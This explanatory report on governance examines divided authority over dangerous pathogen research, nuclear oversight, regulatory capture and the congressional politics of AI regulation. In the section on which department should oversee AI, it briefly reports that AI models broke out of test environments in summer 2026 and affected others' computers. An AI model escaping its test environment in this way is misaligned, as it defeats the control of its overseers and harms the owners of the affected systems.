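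The number of veto players still seems to matter. Nicholas Madden's *Green means stop* (2014) compared countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, and found that those with more veto players tended to adopt fewer climate policies. But the number of policies is a weak measure of how strict they are.

In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They found that more democratic countries made stronger political commitments on climate, such as joining treaties, but that democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. This could mean that democracies promise more than they deliver, but emissions also depend on a country's wealth, industry and available fuels, and can take decades to respond to policy.

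Corruption may be part of the explanation. In *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2018), Marina Povitkina compared 144 countries between 1970 and 2011 and found that more democratic countries had lower carbon dioxide emissions than authoritarian ones only where corruption was low. Her results are correlations, so something else about less corrupt countries could account for the difference.

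Autocrats face fewer veto players, but they may use that freedom to protect polluting industries. China has built more wind and solar power than any other country but has also continued to approve many coal plants.

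## Divided authority and the oversight of dangerous biological research

A government can fail to control a danger, even when nobody blocks a law, because it has split the job among several agencies and none of them has to act. In the United States, for example, several sets of federal rules apply to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, but a privately funded laboratory can fall outside most of them.

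### How divided authority fails

The simplest failure is a gap in authority. Congress usually gives an agency power over a particular substance, industry or source of funding, and a new danger may not fall under any of these. Each agency can then truthfully say that the problem is outside its powers.

Overlap can also cause trouble because each agency may wait for another to act. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose any of n agencies could stop a hazard. An agency that acts loses c, but if none acts, each loses a larger amount, b. A single agency would always act. With several, the model has an equilibrium in which each is indifferent between acting and waiting, and the chance that none acts is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If c is a quarter of b, that chance is about 6% with two agencies and 18% with five. The model also has equilibria in which one particular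 agency always acts because the others expect it to, and naming a lead agency is one way to reach such an equilibrium.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, in Britain, and infected nearby cattle. Investigators blamed leaking drains that a government institute shared with a private vaccine company. Both had known the pipes needed work, but they and the agriculture department had argued for years over who should pay. The department also licensed the site and was one of its main customers.

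The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in 1969, arguing that duplication makes government more reliable, as a spare engine does for an airplane. If two inspectors each miss 20% of hazards, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of hazards will get past both. Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on guarding nuclear sites, that people often slacken when they know someone else is watching, so a second inspector helps only if she doesn't rely on the first.

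Agencies and committees spend time fighting over who is in charge or answering to everyone who claims authority. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found in 2004 that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. It recommended a single main committee in each chamber. Congress created homeland security committees but let many others keep jurisdiction over parts of the subject.

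### Who oversees dangerous pathogens

The strictest American rules come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the Department of Agriculture. Anyone who holds a pathogen or toxin on the program's list, such as anthrax or Ebola, must register, accept inspections and have staff cleared by the FBI, no matter who funds the work. But the list has only a little over 60 entries and leaves out many pathogens that can kill people, including the unmodified virus that causes COVID-19.

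Most of the other rules depend on federal money.

| Rules | Who must follow them | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | Anyone holding a listed pathogen or toxin | Pathogens not on the list |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on genetic engineering | Institutions that receive NIH money for such research | Private laboratories without that money, and work that involves no genetic engineering |
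| Policies on enhanced pandemic pathogens | Researchers with federal funding | Most privately funded research |
| Workplace safety law | Most employers | Risks to the public outside the workplace |

The NIH guidelines on genetic engineering, which date from the 1970s, cover all such research at any institution that takes NIH money for it, including projects that others fund. But the main penalty for breaking them is losing that money, so it does not deter companies that never received any. The government's standard manual on laboratory safety is advisory.

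Federal authority over dangerous research can depend on who funds it, as a dispute over an experiment at Boston University showed. In October 2022, researchers there reported that they had combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with the original COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed eight of ten mice from a strain bred to be vulnerable, while the original virus killed all the mice infected with it. NIH officials said they should have heard about the work beforehand. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself, and that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them. The two sides disagreed about whether the federal government was also entitled to a review.

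### The accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014 CDC scientists in Atlanta sent anthrax that they wrongly believed they had killed to colleagues in less secure laboratories. Dozens of workers may have been exposed, though none fell ill. On July 1 a scientist found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington. At least two still held live virus. The room belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had taken over the laboratory from NIH in 1972, and neither agency had noticed the vials in the four decades since.

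The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with the far deadlier H5N1 strain and shipped it to the Department of Agriculture. The department's scientists had identified the contamination in May, but the CDC's leaders did not hear about it for more than six weeks.

These were failures of routine safety in some of the government's best-funded laboratories. The White House responded partly by turning to a different problem, experiments that deliberately make viruses more dangerous. Scientists had been arguing about such experiments since 2011, when two teams with NIH funding made H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets. On October 17, 2014, the government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It could only ask privately funded researchers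 to stop.

The pause lasted until December 2017. It also halted projects that few people considered reckless, and NIH soon exempted several, including some on MERS. The Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review process for proposals that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. NIH's own staff chose which proposals to send for review, and they sent only a handful over the next five years. The low number could mean that there was little dangerous research or that staff failed to refer proposals that needed review. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the department had not defined its standard for referral clearly enough to tell which was true.

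### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy. It merged the separate rules on enhanced pathogens and on research that could easily be misused, and covered every federal agency that funds such work. Institutions had a year to prepare. On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was to take effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime and threatened violators with the loss of federal research money for up to five years.

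The 120 days ended in early September 2025 without a new policy. Researchers had spent a year preparing for one set of rules and now had to guess what a loosely worded pause covered. That summer, NIH singled out dozens of projects for suspension or further review, including some on tuberculosis, and scientists objected that many of them posed no pandemic risk. The rules kept changing for people federal policy already covered, while those outside it faced almost no rules.

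Trump's order addressed the gap by asking for a strategy, within 180 days, to govern and track such research when the government does not fund it, and for proposals for any new laws needed. The legislative proposals matter more because a president can attach conditions to grants but cannot require a private laboratory to get a license unless Congress has given some agency that power. The main federal statute on dangerous pathogens is still the one Congress passed in 2002, after the anthrax letters, and it covers only listed agents.

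Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board to approve or reject federal funding for high-risk biological research. This would settle who decides on grants, but the board would not oversee most privately funded work.

### What the auditors kept finding

In October 2007, long before the accidents, the GAO warned Congress that no single agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had or was responsible for judging their combined risk. By the GAO's count, the number of laboratories at the second-highest safety level that were registered to work with select agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,495 in 2010.

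In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that the president's national security adviser name one body to regularly evaluate the whole system of high-containment laboratories. In 2013 it reported that nobody had assessed how many of these laboratories the country needed, and it repeated its concerns after the 2014 accidents. These warnings make it hard to argue that officials didn't know about the gaps in oversight.

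A 2017 GAO report found that the select agent program was not fully independent, because the two agencies that run it, the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, also have laboratories that it oversees. They had reduced the conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories. Putting the CDC alone in charge would close some gaps but remove this outside check.

### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through a hole in the wall of a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found people in lab coats, freezers, and nearly a thousand mice. The company, Prestige Biotech, was linked to the sale of pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. Its containers were labeled with the names of infectious agents, including HIV, malaria and tuberculosis.

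No federal oversight system clearly covered the company. It had no federal research grants, so the NIH guidelines and the funding policies did not apply. The FDA regulates test kits but does not license the storage of pathogens. The select agent program would have applied if the company had held a listed pathogen. CDC inspectors who came in May 2023 found labels for at least 20 potentially infectious agents, none of them on the program's list, but did not test the samples.

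A House committee reported in November 2023 that many containers had no label or were marked in code, and that local officials had seen a freezer labeled "Ebola." The CDC replied that it had found no evidence of a select agent and had no authority to go further. So the CDC could investigate further only with evidence that it was unlikely to get without investigating. The committee also reported that local officials had struggled to get the CDC's attention at all until their congressman, Jim Costa, stepped in.

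The city and Fresno County had to deal with it themselves, using building and public health law. After going to court, they destroyed the material in July 2023. Federal prosecutors later charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the business, over the test kits and false statements to the FDA. In early 2026, police and FBI agents found refrigerators of vials in a Las Vegas house linked to him.

Nobody has shown that the Reedley laboratory made anyone in the town ill or that it was developing a weapon, and it may have been only a badly run test-kit business. The case is evidence of a gap in authority more than of danger, because the agencies could not rule out something worse and no one had the job of doing so.

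Canada has closed this gap in law. Since December 2015, anyone there who works with most disease-causing microbes has needed a federal license, regardless of who funds the work. Someone running a hidden laboratory probably wouldn't apply for one, but working without a license would itself be an offense, so inspectors could act without first proving that the laboratory held Ebola.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

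By contrast, Congress once concentrated its oversight of nuclear technology in a single committee. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with nine members from each chamber. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and unlike other joint committees it could send bills to the floor of both the House and the Senate. If the two chambers passed different versions, committee members negotiated the compromise. The law also required the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed."

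This produced legislators who knew the subject well enough to find dangers that the executive branch had missed. In 1960 members visited NATO bases in Europe and saw American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single American sentry. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist traveling with them, took up the idea of an electronic lock. The committee pressed the incoming Kennedy administration, and in June 1962 the president ordered such locks for nuclear weapons in Europe. A committee with jurisdiction over only a small part of the subject, and no access to its secrets, would be unlikely to do the same.

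The committee also wanted to expand the nuclear program. Senator Brien McMahon, one of its chairmen, led a long campaign for bigger weapons and pushed hard for the hydrogen bomb. In the 1950s the committee's Democrats wanted reactors built faster than the Atomic Energy Commission did. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, in *Government of the Atom* (1963), described a committee so powerful that it had taken over part of the executive's job. The committee's members were poorly placed to question the program because they had helped design it.

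A 1957 law shows that the committee both checked the commission and protected the industry. In 1956, the commission had let a company start building a reactor near Detroit despite doubts from the commission's own safety advisers, and had kept their report from the public. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, was furious. The resulting law required the advisers' reports on reactor licenses to be made public, and it also capped the industry's liability for an accident.

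Critics who objected to the program as a whole had no other committee in Congress to turn to. In 1977 Congress abolished the committee and divided its work among several others. Baumgartner and Jones treat the breakup as part of nuclear power's decline, though the industry was already in trouble by then.

The committee's record suggests that people with concentrated authority are better at noticing specific dangers than at questioning whether a program should grow. Concentrating authority has an advantage over dividing it among agencies that each see part of the problem, but it becomes a liability if the people in charge also want the program to succeed and nobody else has the standing to challenge them.

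### Which department should oversee AI?

Federal responsibility for frontier AI is divided in much the same way. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect safety information from developers, the Energy Department to evaluate nuclear, chemical and biological risks, and the Department of Homeland Security to address threats to infrastructure. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The departments kept much of their expertise, and their supporters in Congress have competing plans for it.

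The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models in cooperation with companies. The department knows the developers, but it also exists to promote American business. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own plan in October 2026 that relies on federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

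The Energy Department has supercomputers and scientists cleared to work with nuclear secrets, so it can test whether an AI model gives away dangerous weapons information. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal chose it to run the mandatory testing proposed in their 2025 bill. But later that year Trump put the department in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. The department could end up both promoting and regulating the same technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

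Homeland Security has the best claim to responsibility for attacks on power grids and other infrastructure. But its cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and has less experience testing frontier models. The White House has also given roles to the National Security Agency and the Federal Communications Commission.

Divided authority matters mainly because no single agency has a clear duty to respond when something goes wrong. When AI models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department could study the models, the Department of Homeland Security could help the owners of the affected computers, and the FBI could look for a crime, but no federal law required any of them to inspect the developer.

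A lead agency with that duty would keep agencies from waiting for one another to act, without requiring the others to give up their expertise. But Congress might choose the wrong agency and find the choice hard to reverse. Senator Cruz objected to the AI safety board bill in September partly over concentrated power.

### The dispute over a Senate select committee

Congress also divides authority among its committees. On September 29, Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants one to cover national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections, infrastructure and energy, according to the Office of Senator Gallego. Its work would overlap with that of most of the Senate's permanent committees.

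The idea became part of a leadership contest after Democrats won the Senate in November. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had just compared regulating frontier models to regulating nuclear weapons and airplanes (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). On November 19, he wrote to both candidates for majority leader, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI and suggesting a select committee to "complement" the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wanted rules on outside evaluation and on cyber and biological risks. He did not specify whether the new committee could write bills or only hold hearings.

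Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, the challenger, proposed a bipartisan joint committee that would draft legislation while the existing committees continued their oversight work. The week before, he had complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier" (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The incumbent, Chuck Schumer, was working through the senators about to take over the permanent committees. His spokesperson told Giella that they had spent months on an agenda and would "hit the ground running" in January.

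Schumer won the Senate leadership contest on December 1, reportedly by 38 votes to 12 (Rosenberg, 2026, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’*). His win makes it more likely that the permanent committees will keep control of the bills, but it was not a verdict on the committee, since the contest was about much more than AI.

The best argument for a new committee is that AI falls partly within every permanent committee's remit, so no chair has to take responsibility for all of it. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint committee on a narrower ground, the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. This narrow remit would be easier to defend against rival chairs than Gallego's list.

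In US climate policy, replacing a committee chair apparently did more than creating a new committee without legislative power. In 2007 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming under Ed Markey. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee and was close to the car industry, compared such panels to feathers on a fish, and Pelosi agreed that it would not be able to write legislation. The select committee held many hearings, but the House passed the Waxman-Markey climate bill only after Democrats replaced Dingell with Henry Waxman in November 2008. The bill went through the Energy and Commerce Committee.

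Secrecy is a separate danger. In 2023 Schumer organized nine private forums on AI for senators, with technology executives among the guests. Hickok and Rotenberg, who objected to the forums at the time, argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that they left the press and public with little understanding of the proposals and contributed to the failure of the bills that followed. Schumer blames Republicans for abandoning the negotiations, and since most bills fail anyway, it is hard to tell how much the closed doors mattered. Still, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could defend its secrecy as a way to protect weapons secrets, while most questions about AI law need no such protection.

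Creating a committee may require Republican votes, because opponents can filibuster the Senate resolution and Democrats, with 56 seats, will be four votes short of stopping them. Van Hollen's other proposal, to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, would take money but avoid some of the fight over jurisdiction, since no committee chair would have to give up control of a bill. The office gave committees expert advice on new technologies until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

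## Regulatory capture, from nuclear power to AI

An agency can have clear authority over a danger and still serve the industry it regulates better than it serves the public. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence steers regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. People often allege capture after a disaster, but it is hard to prove. In AI policy, critics attribute both strict and weak rules to it.

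### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake per member often beats a much larger group. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five companies $100 million and be worth $10 to each of 100 million households. The households would gain $1 billion, twice what the companies would lose. But a company that could raise the chance of defeating the rule by ten percentage points would gain $10 million on average, while a household whose letter raised the chance of passing it by one in a million would gain a thousandth of a cent. If the rule passed, a household would benefit whether or not it had written, so most would leave the work to others.

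George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, drew on Olson for his theory of regulation (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Besides subsidies, they want the government to keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and help fix prices. Limits on new competitors can be more valuable than subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms that take a share of it. Stigler noted that the federal board licensing airlines had not allowed a single new major carrier since 1938.

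Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail shipment was short. He expected looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. The limits mostly followed this pattern. The railroads' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

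Stigler's article became the standard reference for the idea of regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out that he never used the phrase in it.

### How an industry can influence its regulator

Companies can gain influence through campaign money, but also in several ways through the ordinary work of regulation. Officials who hope for a job in the industry may avoid making enemies there. That hope can also make them stricter, since a company may prefer to hire someone known for understanding the rules and enforcing them.

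Regulators also depend on companies for technical knowledge, and companies can choose what to tell them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a related problem, information capture, in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than others can check. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the public. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job.

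### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as regulation that departs from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Under this definition, a rule isn't evidence of capture merely because industry likes it.

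One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is a federal limit on cotton dust in factories. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had complied and presumed that the cost of compliance was keeping new competitors out. They reply that inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing any American rule could also explain why nobody objected.

Engstrom (2013) argues that a claim of capture also depends on what the public interest is and on what the regulator would otherwise have done. Since people disagree about the public interest, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket measuring it by the laws Congress has passed. This works for an agency with a statute to enforce, but is less useful for frontier AI, where the complaint is often that Congress hasn't passed a law.

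The evidence does not support some famous claims of regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of broadcasting frequencies, and later scholars blamed established stations that wanted to keep out rivals. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the records found no sign of improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted this decision.

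Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture from strong. Capture is weak if industry influence reduces a rule's value but the rule still does the public more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without the rule. If a rule would have been worth a net $500 million and capture wastes $200 million of that, the public should want to fix the rule, not repeal it. The public would be better off with no rule only if capture cost more than $500 million. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and they think companies now try to weaken rules more often than they seek rules that hurt competitors.

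### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power plants and to regulate their safety. The commission's handling of its own accident research suggests that promoting the industry interfered with regulating it. A study it published in 1957 estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. By 1965, an update for larger reactors had produced estimates as high as 45,000 deaths. The commission consulted industry representatives, who reportedly opposed publication, and did not release the material until 1973.

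At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems would work as promised. Some said their superiors had discouraged them from voicing those doubts.

This is good evidence of a conflict of interest, but weaker evidence of capture. The commission was committed to nuclear power before there was much of an industry to influence it. In the 1950s many utilities were reluctant to build reactors, and the government pushed them with subsidies and a cap on liability. Congress had built the conflict into the agency. Moss and Carpenter cite a similar finding by Christopher Carrigan about the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that critics called captured after the 2010 Gulf oil spill. Voters and legislators had also pushed that agency to favor the industry, and Congress had given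 it aims that could conflict.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975, and its research and promotional work went to another agency. This removed the formal conflict of interest, but the NRC inherited most of the safety staff. Four years later, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

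### Japan before Fukushima

The evidence of capture is stronger in Japan. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, parliament appointed an independent commission of ten people, including a seismologist, two lawyers and a local resident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In July 2012 it concluded that the relationship between the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, amounted to regulatory capture.

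The agency belonged to Japan's economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, so it had the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission. The inquiry also described how the companies' trade federation pressed regulators to delay or soften new requirements. Regulators had decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all power, and had asked the operators to write the justification. By 2006, both the agency and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off its power. The agency knew that TEPCO had not fixed this but did not order it to.

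This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard, since the departures were repeated and the companies sought them. Whether a tougher regulator would have prevented the accident is less certain. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe evacuees damages, because the tsunami was so much larger than forecast that a seawall built to the forecast would probably not have stopped it. One of the four justices dissented. The ruling doesn't clear the regulator of capture, because an agency can neglect its duty even when fulfilling it would have made no difference.

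In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a new regulator outside the economy ministry.

### The opposite complaint about the NRC

Many critics now think the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became too cautious. President Trump noted in a May 2025 executive order that only two of the reactors the agency had authorized for construction since 1978 had entered commercial operation. People blame an agency for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for deaths from coal smoke that a rejected plant would have prevented. Its officials therefore have a reason to ask for another study even when the delay does more harm than good.

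The critics have a point, but the count of two reactors overstates their case. The NRC also licensed about a dozen new reactors in the 2010s that utilities abandoned or never started, mostly because of high costs and cheap natural gas. Reactor orders had also collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident led to stricter rules.

The 2025 order directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk, and to rewrite most of its rules. It also required the agency to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In June, Trump fired one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

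Nuclear companies had wanted faster licensing for years, but Congress had also asked for much the same thing in a bipartisan 2024 law. The change therefore had democratic support, and the companies' wish for it doesn't show that they captured the agency. The risk is that the NRC becomes both promoter and regulator of nuclear power again. Weighing a reactor's benefits is a normal part of regulation, but commissioners will find it harder to do honestly if they think they could lose their jobs for saying no.

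### Early evidence on AI

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how companies influence American policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted the interviews in January and February 2024, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
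| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting included telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China, and steering debates toward the technical details that companies know best. Only one expert mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

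The interviews record what informed people worried about but can't show how much each channel matters. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts they interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which illustrates Engstrom's point that the public interest is hard to define.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines a more visible channel, six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look impossible or un-American. But the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, later introduced a bill to make the testing of advanced models mandatory, which was stricter than most companies wanted.

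Companies can also try to influence federal agencies through written public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out mass mailings and PDF comments shorter than two pages. It then used AI models to find every source the comments cited and to help sort them into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites.

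At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. If companies were using comments to flood agencies with technical evidence, their comments should have contained more of it than the others did. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

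Trade associations complicate this, since many of them represent the same companies. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so firms may leave the detailed argument to them. Self-citation was common among all kinds of commenters, but 38 organizations, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, produced 55% of it. Tran and colleagues think the risk of information capture lies more with these few organizations than with industry as a whole.

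Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A developer can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and an agency may have no other way to get them. The study did not examine whether the evidence changed any decision. Earlier research on other subjects, by Susan Webb Yackee and others, found that business comments disproportionately influenced final rules. A company that can meet officials in private also has less need to persuade them in a public comment.

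### Two opposite accusations

Some critics of AI regulation make Stigler's argument. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that laws written for new technologies tend to favor the largest companies, which help shape them and can best afford to comply. Even a rule that does some good can favor large companies. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug approval, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Proving that drugs are safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it far more easily than small ones.

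Other critics think that capture produces a weak law, a voluntary promise or no action. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles published around four major AI policy events for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. But counting such a claim as capture assumes that it is false or that officials had no good reason to believe it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these instances are reasons to investigate whether capture occurred, but they don't establish that it did.

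The two accusations predict different things, so researchers could test them against each other.

| What to check | If strict rules protect large firms | If weak rules are the captured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What large developers ask for in private | Costly duties that also bind small rivals | Voluntary or vague duties |
| How a bill changes after they lobby | It covers more small firms | It loses duties or penalties |
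| Who bears the cost | Mostly small firms | Hardly anyone |
| What happens after it passes | Fewer new developers appear | Large developers change little |

The cost of compliance is the easiest of these to estimate. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. But California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A $10 million cost would be less than 2% of revenue for any of them, and the smaller company would be exempt from those duties. A law like this does little to keep out startups, and a licensing requirement for every developer would be much more effective at doing so.

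The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also worried mainly about weak rules. Experts raised the use of regulation to hurt competitors in only three interviews, and one of them said such barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The second accusation therefore looks more plausible for frontier AI, but it isn't proven either. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly asked for more federal oversight, and the president and the House Speaker refused. If the companies meant it, the lack of a law went against their wishes. Wei and colleagues report that companies that support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, so records of their lobbyists' requests would be better evidence than their executives' speeches.

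### Separate regulators, public experts and private governance

The nuclear cases support keeping regulators separate from promoters. Separation helps even if industry has not captured the existing agencies, because officials who have to make an industry grow will find it harder to slow it down. This is a reason not to leave the final decision on AI with the Commerce or Energy Department, since both also promote the technology. But separation does not guarantee good judgment, as the complaints about the NRC show, and a new agency would still have to learn about frontier models from the few companies that build them.

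A regulator needs its own technical staff to check what AI companies say. Wei and colleagues recommend building more expertise in government and civil society, with funding independent of the industry. Pay is the main obstacle, because AI companies can offer researchers many times a government salary. Staff hired from these companies may also bring the industry's outlook with them. Moss and Carpenter suggest, among other measures, consulting a range of independent experts and appointing "devil's advocates" within agencies. They also cite work by Nolan McCarty suggesting that, on very complex subjects, relying on industry information can still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

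Fees could pay for public experts. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. Congress requires these fees, and a company that dislikes a decision can't take its money to another regulator, so the arrangement is less of a conflict of interest than it might look.

Under private governance, companies could usually choose their regulator. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to AI companies. The government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. They acknowledge that private regulators might help their customers cheat. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a market with many private regulators would resist capture better than a single public regulator, but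 does not model this. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would also save the government little work on frontier AI, which has only a handful of leading developers.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. A developer could submit to oversight by a government-authorized private body in return for protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks several competing bodies would adapt faster than one central regulator, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Those safeguards are essential because a lax certificate would be worse than none, giving the public little safety while taking away some victims' right to sue.

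The record of private oversight is mixed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit rating agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island, has done much better. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributes this partly to the utilities' fear that an accident at one plant would hurt them all, and partly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could step in if a company ignored the institute. AI developers might share that fear after a serious accident, but for now they are also racing one another.

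An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to design private oversight. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to a random group of factories and paid the auditors fixed fees from a common fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that the assigned auditors were 80% less likely to record a factory as complying when it was not, and that the factories they audited cut their pollution.

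A government could do the same for AI by assigning evaluators to developers, paying the evaluators from a compulsory levy, and retesting some of the models itself. It would still need enough technical staff of its own to do the retesting.

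## Lobbying and election spending

Regulators can enforce only the laws they have, so companies also spend money to influence the legislators who write those laws. In 2026 AI companies expanded their lobbying of Congress, and their executives and investors put tens of millions of dollars into congressional elections. Much of that money came from people who wanted stricter rules.

### How money stops a bill without changing a vote

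Political scientists have spent decades looking for evidence that campaign contributions change how legislators vote, and have found little. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed dozens of studies and found that most showed no clear effect. But most bills never reach a vote, so a company that wants to stop a bill can usually do so before a vote is held.

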